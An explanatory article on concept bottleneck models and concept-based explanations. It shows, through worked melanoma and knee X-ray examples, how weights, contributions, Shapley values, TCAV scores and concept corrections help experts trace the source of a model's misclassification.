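# Concept-based explanations and expert review of model errors in medicine and finance

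## What a concept-based model is and how it can be wrong

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that first estimates properties a specialist would name and could check, then computes its prediction from those estimates. To grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, such a model first estimates whether the image shows bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. To screen a payment, it might first estimate whether the delivery address looks suspicious. The usual alternative is a neural network that goes straight from the pixels or the transaction record to a label and a probability, with no intermediate step that a radiologist or a fraud analyst could read. Researchers propose concept-based models mostly for work in which a person checks the machine's answer and may have to overrule it, so it matters a lot what that person can learn when the answer is wrong.

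*A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) gives an example from dermatology, a system that sorts magnified images of skin lesions into melanoma and nevus (an ordinary mole). First, a vision-language model (a network trained on images paired with text) compares the image with short descriptions of colour, shape, border, pattern, texture, symmetry and elevation, and keeps the ones that match best. A language model then receives those descriptions as plain text and names the disease. On PH2, a collection of only 200 images, the best version reached a balanced accuracy of 85%, which is the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles.

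In one of the printed examples, the system classified a melanoma as a nevus. Most of the descriptions in its list suit a harmless mole: uniform colour, a sharp border, smooth texture and symmetry. But the list also includes an atypical pigment network, irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil, which dermatologists associate with melanoma.

If the model had output only "nevus, 80%", a dermatologist could only have agreed or disagreed. The list lets her check specific entries against the image. She can check whether the lesion is really symmetrical, which is the entry Patrício and colleagues single out for further examination. She can also check whether the veil and streaks are really there and, if so, ask why they counted for so little. A wrong symmetry entry or too little weight on the veil and streaks could explain the mistake, but the list alone does not show which one does.

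### The two halves of the model

The current form of the idea comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, though simpler versions for recognising faces and animals existed by 2009. A *concept* is a property of the input that a domain expert would name and can check; many papers call it an attribute. A concept bottleneck model, or CBM, has two parts. The *concept predictor* g takes the input x, for instance an X-ray, and returns k scores, one for each concept. The *label predictor* f takes those k scores and returns the final prediction:

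ŷ = f(g(x))

The input reaches f only through g(x), and this restriction is the "bottleneck". Two X-rays with identical concept scores therefore get the same grade, however different they look otherwise. The knee model of Koh and colleagues uses ten concepts, and ŷ is a grade on a four-level severity scale. In the skin lesion system, the vision-language model is g and the language model is f.

The label predictor is often very simple. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested CBMs on lay users, with logistic regression over six concepts as the label predictor. Logistic regression multiplies each concept's score by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Such weights can be used in several ways to calculate how much each concept counted in one case. A user can also change a score and have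 the label predictor compute the label again, which is called an *intervention*.

Training a CBM requires examples with concept annotations as well as labels. These annotations are expensive, and *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that using m concepts multiplies the annotation cost by m. Developers can train g and f separately, train g first and then fit f to its output, or train both together. Joint training lets the label influence the concept scores. This can improve accuracy, but it may also cause leakage, where a score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Koh and colleagues therefore measure *concept accuracy*, how well g predicts the concepts, separately from *task accuracy*, how well the whole model predicts the label.

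### Concepts read out of an ordinary network, and heatmaps

Concept-based explanations can also come from models that weren't built around concepts. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) separates ante-hoc methods, in which concepts take part in the prediction, from post-hoc methods, which analyse a network after training. The best-known post-hoc method, TCAV, dates from 2018. Its user collects examples with and without a concept, such as stripes, runs both groups through the network, and fits a linear classifier that separates them by the network's internal activity. The result is a *concept vector*, a direction in the network's internal representation that tracks the presence of stripes.

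The difference matters considerably to someone reviewing a mistake, because a CBM computes the label only from the concept scores. A concept vector is fitted to a network that has already been trained, and its reading may be accurate even if the network reaches its answer another way. Koh and colleagues add that post-hoc methods fail when the network never learned the concept, and that they offer no straightforward way to correct a concept. They also tried reading the concepts out of ordinary networks trained on the same tasks. On birds, the readings were wrong for 9.3% of attributes, against about 3% for the CBMs, and on knee X-rays the typical error was 0.68, against about 0.53. The networks were small by present standards, so the size of the gap may not carry over to newer ones.

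The boundary is also less clear than the two names suggest. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes "post-hoc CBMs", which take an existing network, measure how closely its representation of an image aligns with each concept vector, and use those measurements as concept scores. It helps a reviewer to know whether the model computed the displayed label from the concepts shown beside it.

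Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, are the more familiar kind of explanation in medical imaging. They colour the regions of an image that most influenced the output, although *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) notes that they only approximate these regions. Their basic limitation, according to *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025), is that they show where in the input the model responded but not what it responded to. If the edge of a knee joint is coloured red, the model may have responded to a bone spur, a narrowed gap or a flaw in the image, and the radiologist has to work out which. A heatmap of the misdiagnosed melanoma would most likely have highlighted the lesion, as would a heatmap of a lesion the system got right.

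Some methods now combine concepts with heatmaps. The model in *Show and Tell* (2025) lists the concepts that contributed most and draws a separate heatmap for each. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for ordinary networks, using concept vectors. A dermatologist who reads "irregular streaks" can then also see where the heatmap places them.

### Four sources of a mistake

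A *misclassified case* is one whose predicted label differs from the reference label, such as a biopsy result or a radiologist's grade. In a CBM, the error can come from the concept scores, the way f weighs them, the list of concepts, or the reference label itself. These sources are hard to tell apart in real datasets because nobody knows the true rule that connects concepts to labels. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this problem by generating pictures of two types of fictional robots. They chose the rule that determines a robot's type from body parts such as feet and knees.

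**The model can predict a concept wrongly.** Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who notices that what the model scored as a bone spur is an image artifact. The label predictor may be sound in this case, even though its input is wrong. Patrício and colleagues describe the same failure in their results, where features typical of melanoma, wrongly predicted for a mole, lead the language model to a wrong diagnosis.

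How much one wrong concept matters depends on f. If the label requires all m concepts to be present, and each score is wrong independently with probability ε, then a case in which all are present is mislabelled with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^m. With 27 concepts, about 24% of such cases are mislabelled if the error rate per concept is 1%, and about 56% if it is 3%. Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar effect in a model that checks completed Sudoku grids against 27 rules. Blurring the images made each concept only a few points less accurate, but the share of grids with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. A weighted sum is usually less sensitive to a single error, but it can amplify an error in a concept that carries a large weight (*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, 2025).

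**The concepts were right and the label predictor weighed them badly.** Many skin images have dark corners, a by-product of the instrument that took them. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Models Decision* (2023) reports that dark corners are much more common among the melanomas in one widely used collection. A model with "dark corners" on its list of concepts could detect them perfectly and still be wrong to count them as evidence of cancer. The paper also cites an earlier result in which a model, with the lesions completely covered, still ranked a melanoma above a benign lesion about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), an expert marks background concepts such as "beach" or "grass" as ones a bird classifier should not use.

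An inaccurate concept predictor can also make a wrong weight harder to detect. In the robot experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues forbade the model to give the concept "has knees" a negative weight, a rule that a practitioner might plausibly impose. The true weight was negative, so the rule set it to zero. Accuracy rose because the concept predictor recognised knees no better than chance, and the weight had mostly been passing on its errors. The harm appeared only when the concepts were corrected, which improved the restricted model by 1 to 2 points and the unrestricted model by about 8.

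**A needed concept was missing from the list.** Patrício and colleagues say their skin concepts align with the ABCDE rule for spotting melanoma, in which E usually stands for "evolving", meaning that the lesion changes over time. Their list has no concept for this, and a single photograph could not show it. A reviewer might confirm every entry and still have no way to record that the mole has grown.

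Skirzyński and colleagues measured this with the robots. They trained one model on a list that named only six of ten foot shapes, roughly what an annotator would write down after seeing a limited sample. When they replaced every concept score with its true value, the model was right on 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with unfamiliar ones. With the complete list, the figures were 93% and 91%. Three more elaborate architectures let some image information bypass the listed concepts, but this did not make up for the missing concepts. Even with corrected concepts, none of the three beat an ordinary network.

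**The reference label is wrong, or the case is ambiguous.** Borra and colleagues list disagreement between observers among the factors that undermine labels in digital pathology, where specialists examine tissue on scanned slides. The knee grade is also a judgement, which a radiologist makes by looking at joint space and bone spurs. When a model gives the neighbouring grade, it is not obvious whether the model or the radiologist is wrong. Labels confirmed by biopsy are more reliable, which is a reason to trust error counts on biopsy-verified skin images somewhat more.

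The concept annotations are also open to doubt. Five of the ten datasets that CBM researchers use most are medical, and Skirzyński and colleagues mark four of those five as containing subjective concepts. Two of the four, PH2 and Derm7pt, are among the three datasets used for the skin lesion system. So when an experiment replaces a predicted concept with the "true" one, the replacement may be an opinion that a second dermatologist would disagree with.

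The misdiagnosed melanoma could fit under more than one of these headings. The symmetry entry may have been false, or it may have been true and the language model gave too little weight to the veil and the streaks. Changing the entry and asking for a new diagnosis would help show which happened.

### Reviewing with and without the answer

In *retrospective review*, the expert already knows the right answer, from a biopsy or a completed fraud investigation, and looks for the cause of a known mistake. In *live review*, the case is still open, and the expert has to decide whether the model's prediction is wrong.

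A dermatologist without the biopsy result would have no special reason to doubt that the lesion is symmetric, because symmetry agrees with the diagnosis of nevus. It becomes suspicious once she knows that the lesion was a melanoma. Before the biopsy, the group of melanoma patterns stands out in an otherwise benign list, but many harmless moles have one or two unusual features. A list with nothing unusual in it can also be misleading, because it doesn't show that a concept is missing. Fraud analysts face a similar problem when they decide whether to release a payment, because the customer complaint that would settle the question may arrive weeks later.

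Much of the evidence for correcting concepts comes from retrospective studies and simulation. Patrício and colleagues simulated the clinician by replacing all predicted concepts with the dataset's annotations. This *oracle correction* assumes a reviewer who never errs about a concept. Skirzyński and colleagues varied the reviewer's accuracy in their experiment with the robots. Their standard CBM with the complete concept list was right 84.5% of the time before correction and 92% after a perfect reviewer checked every concept. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised the model's accuracy only to 86%, below the 88% of an ordinary network that used no concepts.

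Bogani and colleagues tested the live situation with 705 people recruited online, who were not specialists. Participants either judged emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or told two species of sparrow apart. Those who had the model's support each saw ten predictions, two of them wrong, and were not told which two. No participants were told afterwards whether an answer was right, partly because in practice people may not be able to check a decision immediately.

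## How much each concept counted in a prediction

The list of concepts for the misdiagnosed melanoma did not show whether the veil and the streaks had too little influence on the prediction. To find out, a reviewer needs a number for each concept, and researchers have proposed several ways to calculate one. Some measure how the label predictor uses a concept in general, while others measure how the concept affected one prediction or how that prediction would change if an expert corrected the concept. These measures can rank the same four concepts in different orders, so a reviewer who confuses them may check the wrong concept first.

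### Weights and contributions

When the label predictor is a logistic regression, it first computes a score

s = w₀ + w₁ĉ₁ + … + w_mĉ_m

where ĉ_k is the concept predictor's score for concept k, w_k is that concept's weight, and w₀ is a constant. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so s = 0 corresponds to 50%. The usual names for s are log-odds and logit.

The *global weight* w_k is the amount by which s rises when the concept goes from fully absent (0) to fully present (1), and it is the same for every case. A dermatologist can read the weights before the model is used on any patient and object that, for example, dark corners should not count towards cancer. But a large weight on the veil does not help explain why the model called a particular lesion benign if it detected no veil there.

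The *contribution* of a concept to one case is its weight times the distance of its score from a baseline μ_k:

contribution = w_k(ĉ_k − μ_k)

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give this formula for linear models, with the average score as the baseline. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between this case's score and the score of a case with every concept at its baseline. (Lundberg and Lee print the constant w₀ as the starting value, which is only right if the weighted averages happen to sum to zero.)

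With more than two classes, each class has its own weights. The bird classifier of Koh and colleagues has a linear label predictor with 112 attributes as inputs and 200 species as outputs, so each attribute has 200 weights and makes a separate contribution to each species' score. A white breast may add the same large amount to the scores of two gull species. To explain why the model predicted one gull rather than the other, a reviewer has to subtract one species' contributions from the other's.

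### An invented melanoma

The lesion, weights and scores in this example are invented. A model computes a malignancy score from four concepts:

s = −2.5 + 2.5a + 2.0b + 1.0c − 1.5d

Here a is an atypical pigment network, b a blue-whitish veil, c irregular streaks and d a sharp border, which counts against melanoma. For a lesion that is a melanoma, the concept predictor gives scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, so s = −2.5 + 2.25 + 0.2 + 0.9 − 1.35 = −0.5. This gives a melanoma probability of 0.38, so the model wrongly classifies the lesion as benign.

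An expert examines the image, finds all four features clearly present, and sets each concept to 1. The *correction effect* of a concept is the change in the output when the expert's value c*_k replaces the predicted score ĉ_k and the other scores stay the same. For a weighted sum, this effect equals w_k(c*_k − ĉ_k).

| Concept | Weight | Model's score | Contribution (baseline 0) | Correction effect | Probability after this correction alone |
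|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: atypical network | 2.5 | 0.9 | +2.25 | +0.25 | 0.44 |
| b: blue-whitish veil | 2.0 | 0.1 | +0.20 | +1.80 | 0.79 |
| c: irregular streaks | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.90 | +0.10 | 0.40 |
| d: sharp border | −1.5 | 0.9 | −1.35 | −0.15 | 0.34 |

The concept that contributes most to a prediction need not be the one that caused the mistake. The network has the largest weight and the largest contribution, so a reviewer who starts at the top of the contribution list will check it first. The reviewer will find that the network is really there, but will be no closer to the cause of the mistake. The veil has the smallest contribution of the four, yet it is the only concept whose correction changes the diagnosis.

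This will often happen when the concept predictor misses a feature, because the score is then close to zero, and so is the contribution from a baseline of zero, however large the weight. By contrast, if the lesion had been a harmless mole and the network an artifact scored at 0.9, the contribution would have been +2.25 and the correction effect −2.25. Ranking concepts by contribution is therefore a reasonable way to find falsely detected features, but a poor way to find missed ones.

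A reviewer could also wrongly blame the border for a wrong benign diagnosis, because it is the only concept that pushed the score towards benign. The expert agrees that the border is sharp, and raising its score from 0.9 to 1 makes the prediction slightly worse. If she thinks a sharp border should count for less in a lesion with a veil, she disagrees with the label predictor, and she can't express that by correcting a concept score.

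The arithmetic proves that the two rankings can differ, but not how often they do in practice. It also assumes that each score measures the concept it is named after, which leakage can make false. A correction effect measures a change in the model's prediction, not in the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Replacing a wrong swelling score with the right one can improve the predicted grade, but reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

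### The smallest change that flips the label

A reviewer can also ask what is the smallest change that would alter the model's answer. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) cites the usual definition of such a counterfactual explanation as the closest data point that the classifier labels differently. With a CBM, the reviewer can search over concept scores instead of pixels.

In the invented case, s has to rise by a little more than 0.5. Raising the veil score from 0.1 to just above 0.35 would be enough, as would lowering the border score from 0.9 to just below 0.57. Changing the network score alone would not be enough, because it would have to exceed 1.

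The closest change that flips the prediction depends on how we measure distance. If we use straight-line distance across all four scores, the closest change alters every concept a little. The network score changes most, from 0.90 to 0.99, and the veil score goes only from 0.10 to 0.17. A dermatologist would learn almost nothing from this change. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), which searches for changes that flip the predictions of ordinary image classifiers, therefore requires that only a few concepts change.

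Even a counterfactual with one concept can alter something the model described correctly. Blurring the border in the model's description would flip the diagnosis, as would adding the veil, but the border really is sharp. The search uses only the model, so it cannot show which change would make the description more accurate. A correction effect requires the expert's reading of the image, so it is more informative about a mistake but harder to obtain.

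### Label predictors that are not weighted sums

The knee model of Koh and colleagues uses a small three-layer neural network as its label predictor, which has no single weight for each concept. How much a bone spur matters may depend on whether the joint space is narrow. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, are the most common way to divide the output in such cases. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the concepts in the set S are known. The Shapley value of concept k, out of m concepts, is

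φ_k = Σ_S [|S|!(m − |S| − 1)!/m!] · [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out k. In words, one reveals the concepts one at a time in random order, notes how far the output moves when k appears, and averages over all the orders.

In another invented case, a label predictor adds 3 points to the severity score only if an X-ray shows both bone spurs and a narrow joint space. If both are present, deleting either one alone removes all 3 points, so scoring each sign by its own deletion would assign 6 points in total. Their Shapley values are 1.5 each. If either sign were enough to add the 3 points, deleting just one would change nothing, but the Shapley values would still be 1.5 each. In that case, if the model had wrongly detected both signs, correcting each one alone from the original scores would show no effect, and a reviewer might conclude that neither contributed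 to the error.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) relates the common measures of concept importance to these ideas. The "concept causal effect", which switches one concept on and off, corresponds to leaving one out. ConceptSHAP corresponds to Shapley values, and TCAV to a gradient.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a given v, Shapley values are the only additive division with three properties. The values add up to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's value does not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every combination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem does not specify which v to use, and that this choice affects the result.

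In a weighted sum, revealing concept k changes the output by w_k(ĉ_k − μ_k) regardless of which concepts were revealed before it, provided that the unknown concepts stay at their baselines. The concept's contribution, averaged over all orders, is therefore this same amount. Without this formula, exact computation needs the output for all 2^m sets of known concepts, which is 1,024 sets for the ten knee concepts and about 5 × 10³³ for the 112 bird attributes. The bird model is linear, so the formula applies to it.

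The shortcut works for the log-odds but not for every quantity a user may care about. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021), a study of credit risk models, finds that the same model has different Shapley values for its probability, its log-odds and its yes-or-no decision, and that the reference points differ too. The difference is large for the invented melanoma when the output is 1 for malignant and 0 for benign, and the baseline has every concept absent. The network and the streaks then get 1/6 each, and the border gets −1/3. The veil, which caused the error, gets exactly 0 because its score of 0.1 never changes the decision, whatever order the concepts are added in.

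Some Shapley measures describe a whole model rather than a single case. ConceptSHAP, from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), divides a "completeness score" among concepts. The score measures how well a set of concepts can reproduce a network's predictions. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a related global measure, SAGE, to compare the concepts as a group with a side channel that bypasses them. These measures help a developer judge the model, but a concept that ranks high on them may still have been absent or wrongly scored in the case under review.

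### Baselines and correlated concepts

The contributions in the invented example used a baseline of zero, which compares the lesion with one that has none of the four features. Comparing it with an average lesion is equally natural. Suppose the model runs in a clinic where most referred lesions have an atypical network, and the average scores for the four features are 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. The lesion's score of 0.9 for atypical network is then close to average, so that feature's contribution drops from 2.25 to 0.25.

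| Concept | Baseline 0 | Average lesion | Average lesion, with b and c correlated | Expert's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: atypical network | +2.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| b: blue-whitish veil | +0.20 | −0.40 | −0.80 | −1.80 |
| c: irregular streaks | +0.90 | +0.70 | +1.10 | −0.10 |
| d: sharp border | −1.35 | −0.45 | −0.45 | +0.15 |
| Score at the baseline | −2.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

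All the columns describe the same model and lesion, and each adds up to the same score of −0.5, but the network ranks first in one column, the streaks in two, and the veil in the last. When the expert's values are the baseline, each contribution is the correction effect with its sign reversed, so the faulty concept ranks first. That baseline is available only after someone has checked the concepts. Reviewers need to know which baseline an interface used for the contributions it displays.

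The third column accounts for the fact that some concepts occur together. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of filling in a concept whose value is not yet known in the Shapley calculation. *Interventional* values ignore the known concepts when filling it in, and for a linear model they give the contribution formula above. *Observational* values use the value expected given the known concepts. The third column uses observational values, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between veil and streaks, equal spread, and normally distributed scores, as Chen and colleagues do. Strong streaks then raise the expected veil score to 0.65. The actual score of 0.1 is far below that, so the veil moves from third place to second.

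In a simulation, Chen and colleagues used the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ with all three inputs equal to 1. With independent inputs, the values are 1, 2 and 3. As the correlation between x₂ and x₃ rises towards 1, their observational values both move towards 2.5, even though the model still multiplies x₂ by 2 and x₃ by 3.

Observational values can give credit to something the model never used. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit because it correlates with them. This could help an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a forbidden attribute through a substitute, but it would mislead a doctor looking for the input that produced a wrong prediction.

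Another experiment compared the two versions on loan data. A logistic regression predicted default, and the experiment set up to ten of each applicant's features to their average values, one at a time, in the order each version ranked them. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the amount removed from the model's output when that feature is set to its average. The test confirms that the interventional version describes the model. But because the changes to applicants were simulated, it does not show that real applicants could make them, or would repay more reliably if they did.

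Interventional values also have a drawback, because filling in unknown concepts separately creates combinations that never occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how the model must then extrapolate to inputs far from its training data. This is harmless for a weighted sum, but with a label predictor like the knee network, part of a concept's value could come from X-rays no patient would have. I would be cautious about small differences between concepts' values there.

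Correlation can also affect the weights. Suppose veil and streaks had always received identical scores in training. A label predictor with their weights exchanged, 1.0 for the veil and 2.0 for the streaks, would have fitted the data equally well. On the invented lesion, where the two scores differ, this predictor gives s = +0.3 and a diagnosis of malignant. The missed veil would still be a concept error, but it would no longer cause a wrong label. Chen and colleagues describe a related effect of the fitting method. Lasso regression tends to select a few features from a correlated group, while Elastic Net spreads the weight among them.

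### Sensitivity to a concept vector

An ordinary network has no concept scores to multiply by weights. TCAV uses a derivative along a concept vector instead. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, first circulated it a year before its formal publication. They take the activity z that an image produces at a chosen layer and ask how the class's logit h changes when z moves slightly in the direction of the concept vector v:

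S = ∇h(z) · v

If S is positive for "stripes" and "zebra", a small step towards stripes raises the zebra logit. The *TCAV score* of a class is the share of its images for which S is positive. A score near 1 means that a small step towards the concept almost always raises the class's logit, and a score near 0.5 means that the effect has no consistent direction.

S measures how the output would respond to a little more of the concept, not how much the concept contributed. In a linear CBM, the corresponding derivative is w_k. For the invented model, it would be 2.5 for the network and 2.0 for the veil on every lesion, whether or not either feature was present. The class score uses only the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image gets a perfect 1. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) replaces the derivative with a finite step, which also captures nonlinear changes.

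To test TCAV, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word written on it that was sometimes wrong. They estimated how much each network relied on these captions by removing them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the estimates. They also showed heatmaps from some of the networks to 50 people recruited online, who correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The participants didn't see TCAV scores, so the experiment is stronger evidence against heatmaps than it is for TCAV as an aid to people.

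The medical example was diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from 0 to 4. The model often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). For level 1, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of level 2, and the doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like the model to give it less weight. The aneurysms may explain this recurring error, but only one expert gave an opinion. TCAV did not identify which patients the model had misgraded because of the aneurysms, and nobody changed the model to test the explanation.

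The scores can also be unstable. Any set of images, even a random one, yields a concept vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that collecting more examples may not stabilize the score of a concept with no real influence. The vector settles, but S stays so close to zero that small fluctuations keep changing its sign. *α-TCAV* therefore replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, so an S near zero counts as about one half.

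The method used to fit the vector also affects the score. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that vectors from support vector machines, a widely used linear classifier, can produce arbitrary TCAV scores. In a test on artificial birds, noise in such a vector made the concept "wing" appear to have a negative influence when its true influence was positive. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that a vector may mix in other concepts, depend on where in the image the concept appears, or lack an equivalent in another layer. A reviewer should see results from more than one layer and more than one fit before attributing an error to a concept.

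### An exact decomposition: FaCT

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a deep image classifier whose output splits exactly into concept contributions. Its "B-cos" layers have no constant terms, and for any image their whole computation reduces to one weighted sum, with weights that depend on the image. At a chosen layer, a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites internal activity as a combination of a few learned patterns) replaces the original activity with its reconstruction. The rest of the classifier receives only that reconstruction, so each logit is exactly the sum of the patterns' contributions. In one example, a pattern for the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photos, fell by less than 3 percentage points.

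The autoencoder learns 8,192 or 16,384 patterns without an expert choosing the concepts in advance, and people work out what each pattern stands for by looking at the images that activate it. In one study, 38 volunteers found the patterns much easier to interpret than the individual channels of the original network. They still gave some patterns low ratings, so an exact account of what the model computed can be hard to read.

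A concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it, even when the contributions add up exactly to the model's output. The weights depend on the image's concept activations, so deleting one concept can change the weights of those that remain. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore removed concepts from most to least important on 400 images from 50 classes and measured how fast the logit and the accuracy fell. Ranking concepts by contribution produced a steeper fall than ranking them by either of two approximate measures, saliency (based on the gradient) and Sobol indices (based on how the output varies when concepts are randomly masked).

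Part of the fall came from a small set of patterns that were active in every image, and removing those damages any prediction. When these patterns were left in place, the sharp drop at the early layers disappeared, but FaCT's contributions still did better than the other two measures. Because there were so many concepts, the experimenters computed the Sobol indices with 4 sampling designs, where earlier work used 32. This put the indices at a disadvantage, and computing them still took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image. The result supports FaCT's contributions as a ranking of what the model relied on, but the test didn't involve anyone looking for the cause of a mistake.

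Parchami-Araghi and colleagues give one example of a mistake, a photo of a basketball game that the model classified as volleyball. Heatmaps for the two classes did not make the reason clear. The concept contributions show that four concepts support both answers: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. A fifth concept supports only volleyball, and a sixth supports only basketball. An older method, CRAFT, finds separate concepts for each class, and in the same photo it listed a floor concept twice without connecting the two.

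The confusion is understandable because the two sports share these visual patterns. But the shared patterns explain the choice of volleyball only if they added more to the volleyball logit than to the basketball logit, as with the two gulls. The pattern that supports only volleyball is a more obvious explanation. Deleting it and recomputing both logits would test this, but the published example doesn't include that test.

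## Knee X-rays: correcting concepts to find the source of a mistake

Interventions, which correct a model's concept scores, can help show whether a wrong score caused a mistake. Koh and colleagues tried them on knee X-rays, and later papers still follow their protocol. A reviewer can make the same corrections for a single misgraded knee.

### The knees and their grades

The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which followed people with knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The dataset contains 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where an observation is one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, from 0 to 4. *U2-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark for medical vision-language models, summarises the grades. Grade 0 means no signs of the disease, and grade 1 means doubtful narrowing of the joint space and perhaps tiny bone spurs. Grade 2 means definite spurs,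 and grade 3 means definite narrowing as well. Grade 4 means large spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis (hardening of the bone) and definite deformity.

Radiologists also recorded 18 individual findings. Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training data, because the network could not learn them from so few examples. The remaining ten are bone spurs and sclerosis on the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and shin bone, and narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the joint.

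The radiologists assessed these findings, except narrowing, only in participants who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. The concepts then could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

### Three ways to train the two halves

In *independent* training, the concept predictor g learns from the annotated concepts, and the label predictor f learns the grade from those same annotations. During training, f never receives a score that g produced. *Sequential* training fits g in the same way but then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to errors that g tends to make. *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising

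label error + λ · concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. A very large λ approaches sequential training, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary network with no reason to match the named concepts.

| Training | Knee grade: root mean square error | Bird species: error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

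On the knee X-rays, the sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate than the standard network, by about 0.02 of a grade. The independent model's results varied too much between training runs to tell whether it was more or less accurate than the standard network. On the bird images, the standard network was more accurate than all three. Training with concepts also needed less data on the knee X-rays, where a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the dataset did as well as the standard network trained on all of it.

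Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation in the form of a bound. They consider a simplified case in which d inputs determine k concepts through a linear formula, and the concepts determine the label through another, with random noise at each step. A model's *excess error* is how much larger its mean squared error is than that of the best possible predictor. As the training set grows, the independent model's excess error divided by the standard model's is at most

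(k/d · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in the label and σ_C² that of the noise in the concepts. This is a weighted average of k/d and 1. It is close to k/d when most of the noise is in the label, and close to 1 when most of it is in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 100 inputs and four times as much noise variance in the label as in the concepts, the bound is 0.28.

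According to the bound, concepts help most when there are few of them compared with the inputs and experts can annotate them more consistently than the label. Both excess errors shrink towards zero with more data, so the bound describes how fast the models learn. It also assumes that the listed concepts contain all the information in the input that matters for the label, so it does not apply when a concept is missing.

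### Replacing the scores with true values

To measure how much wrong concepts added to the model's error, Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with their true values, correcting one more concept at each step. They used the same order for every knee, starting with the concept whose correction alone had helped most on the validation set. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

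The independent model was slightly less accurate than the other two before correction, but the most accurate once all ten concepts were set to their annotated values. Its label predictor had learned from annotations, so the corrected scores resembled its training data, while the other label predictors had learned from g's scores, which have a different distribution. In a control model, trained jointly with a λ of only 0.01, inserting the true concepts made the grades slightly worse. Replacing the small neural network f with a linear one had little effect on accuracy before correction but made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

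For the birds, Koh and colleagues also had to decide how large a correction should be. The label predictors in the sequential and joint models receive each concept's log-odds, and no particular log-odds value means "present". They used the 95th percentile of the training values for a concept that was present and the 5th for one that was absent. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead adds a fixed amount to the score of every concept that is present, and finds that a mild increase best balances fixing wrong predictions with preserving right ones. A reviewer's result may therefore depend partly on how large a correction the software applies.

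### Reviewing one misgraded knee

Suppose a knee's reference grade is 2 on the merged scale, and the model outputs 1.2. A radiologist can look for the cause in four steps.

1. She writes down her own reading of the concepts she doubts, before she sees how they affect the grade.
2. She replaces all of those scores together and recomputes the grade.
3. If the grade recovers, she puts the model's scores back one at a time to find which correction was necessary.
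4. If it does not recover, she checks the remaining concepts and recomputes again.

If she finds that the model missed narrowing on the inner side, and correcting that concept raises the output to 1.9, the error came from the concept predictor. If the output is still 1.3 after she corrects all ten concepts, she should suspect the label predictor, a missing concept or the reference grade.

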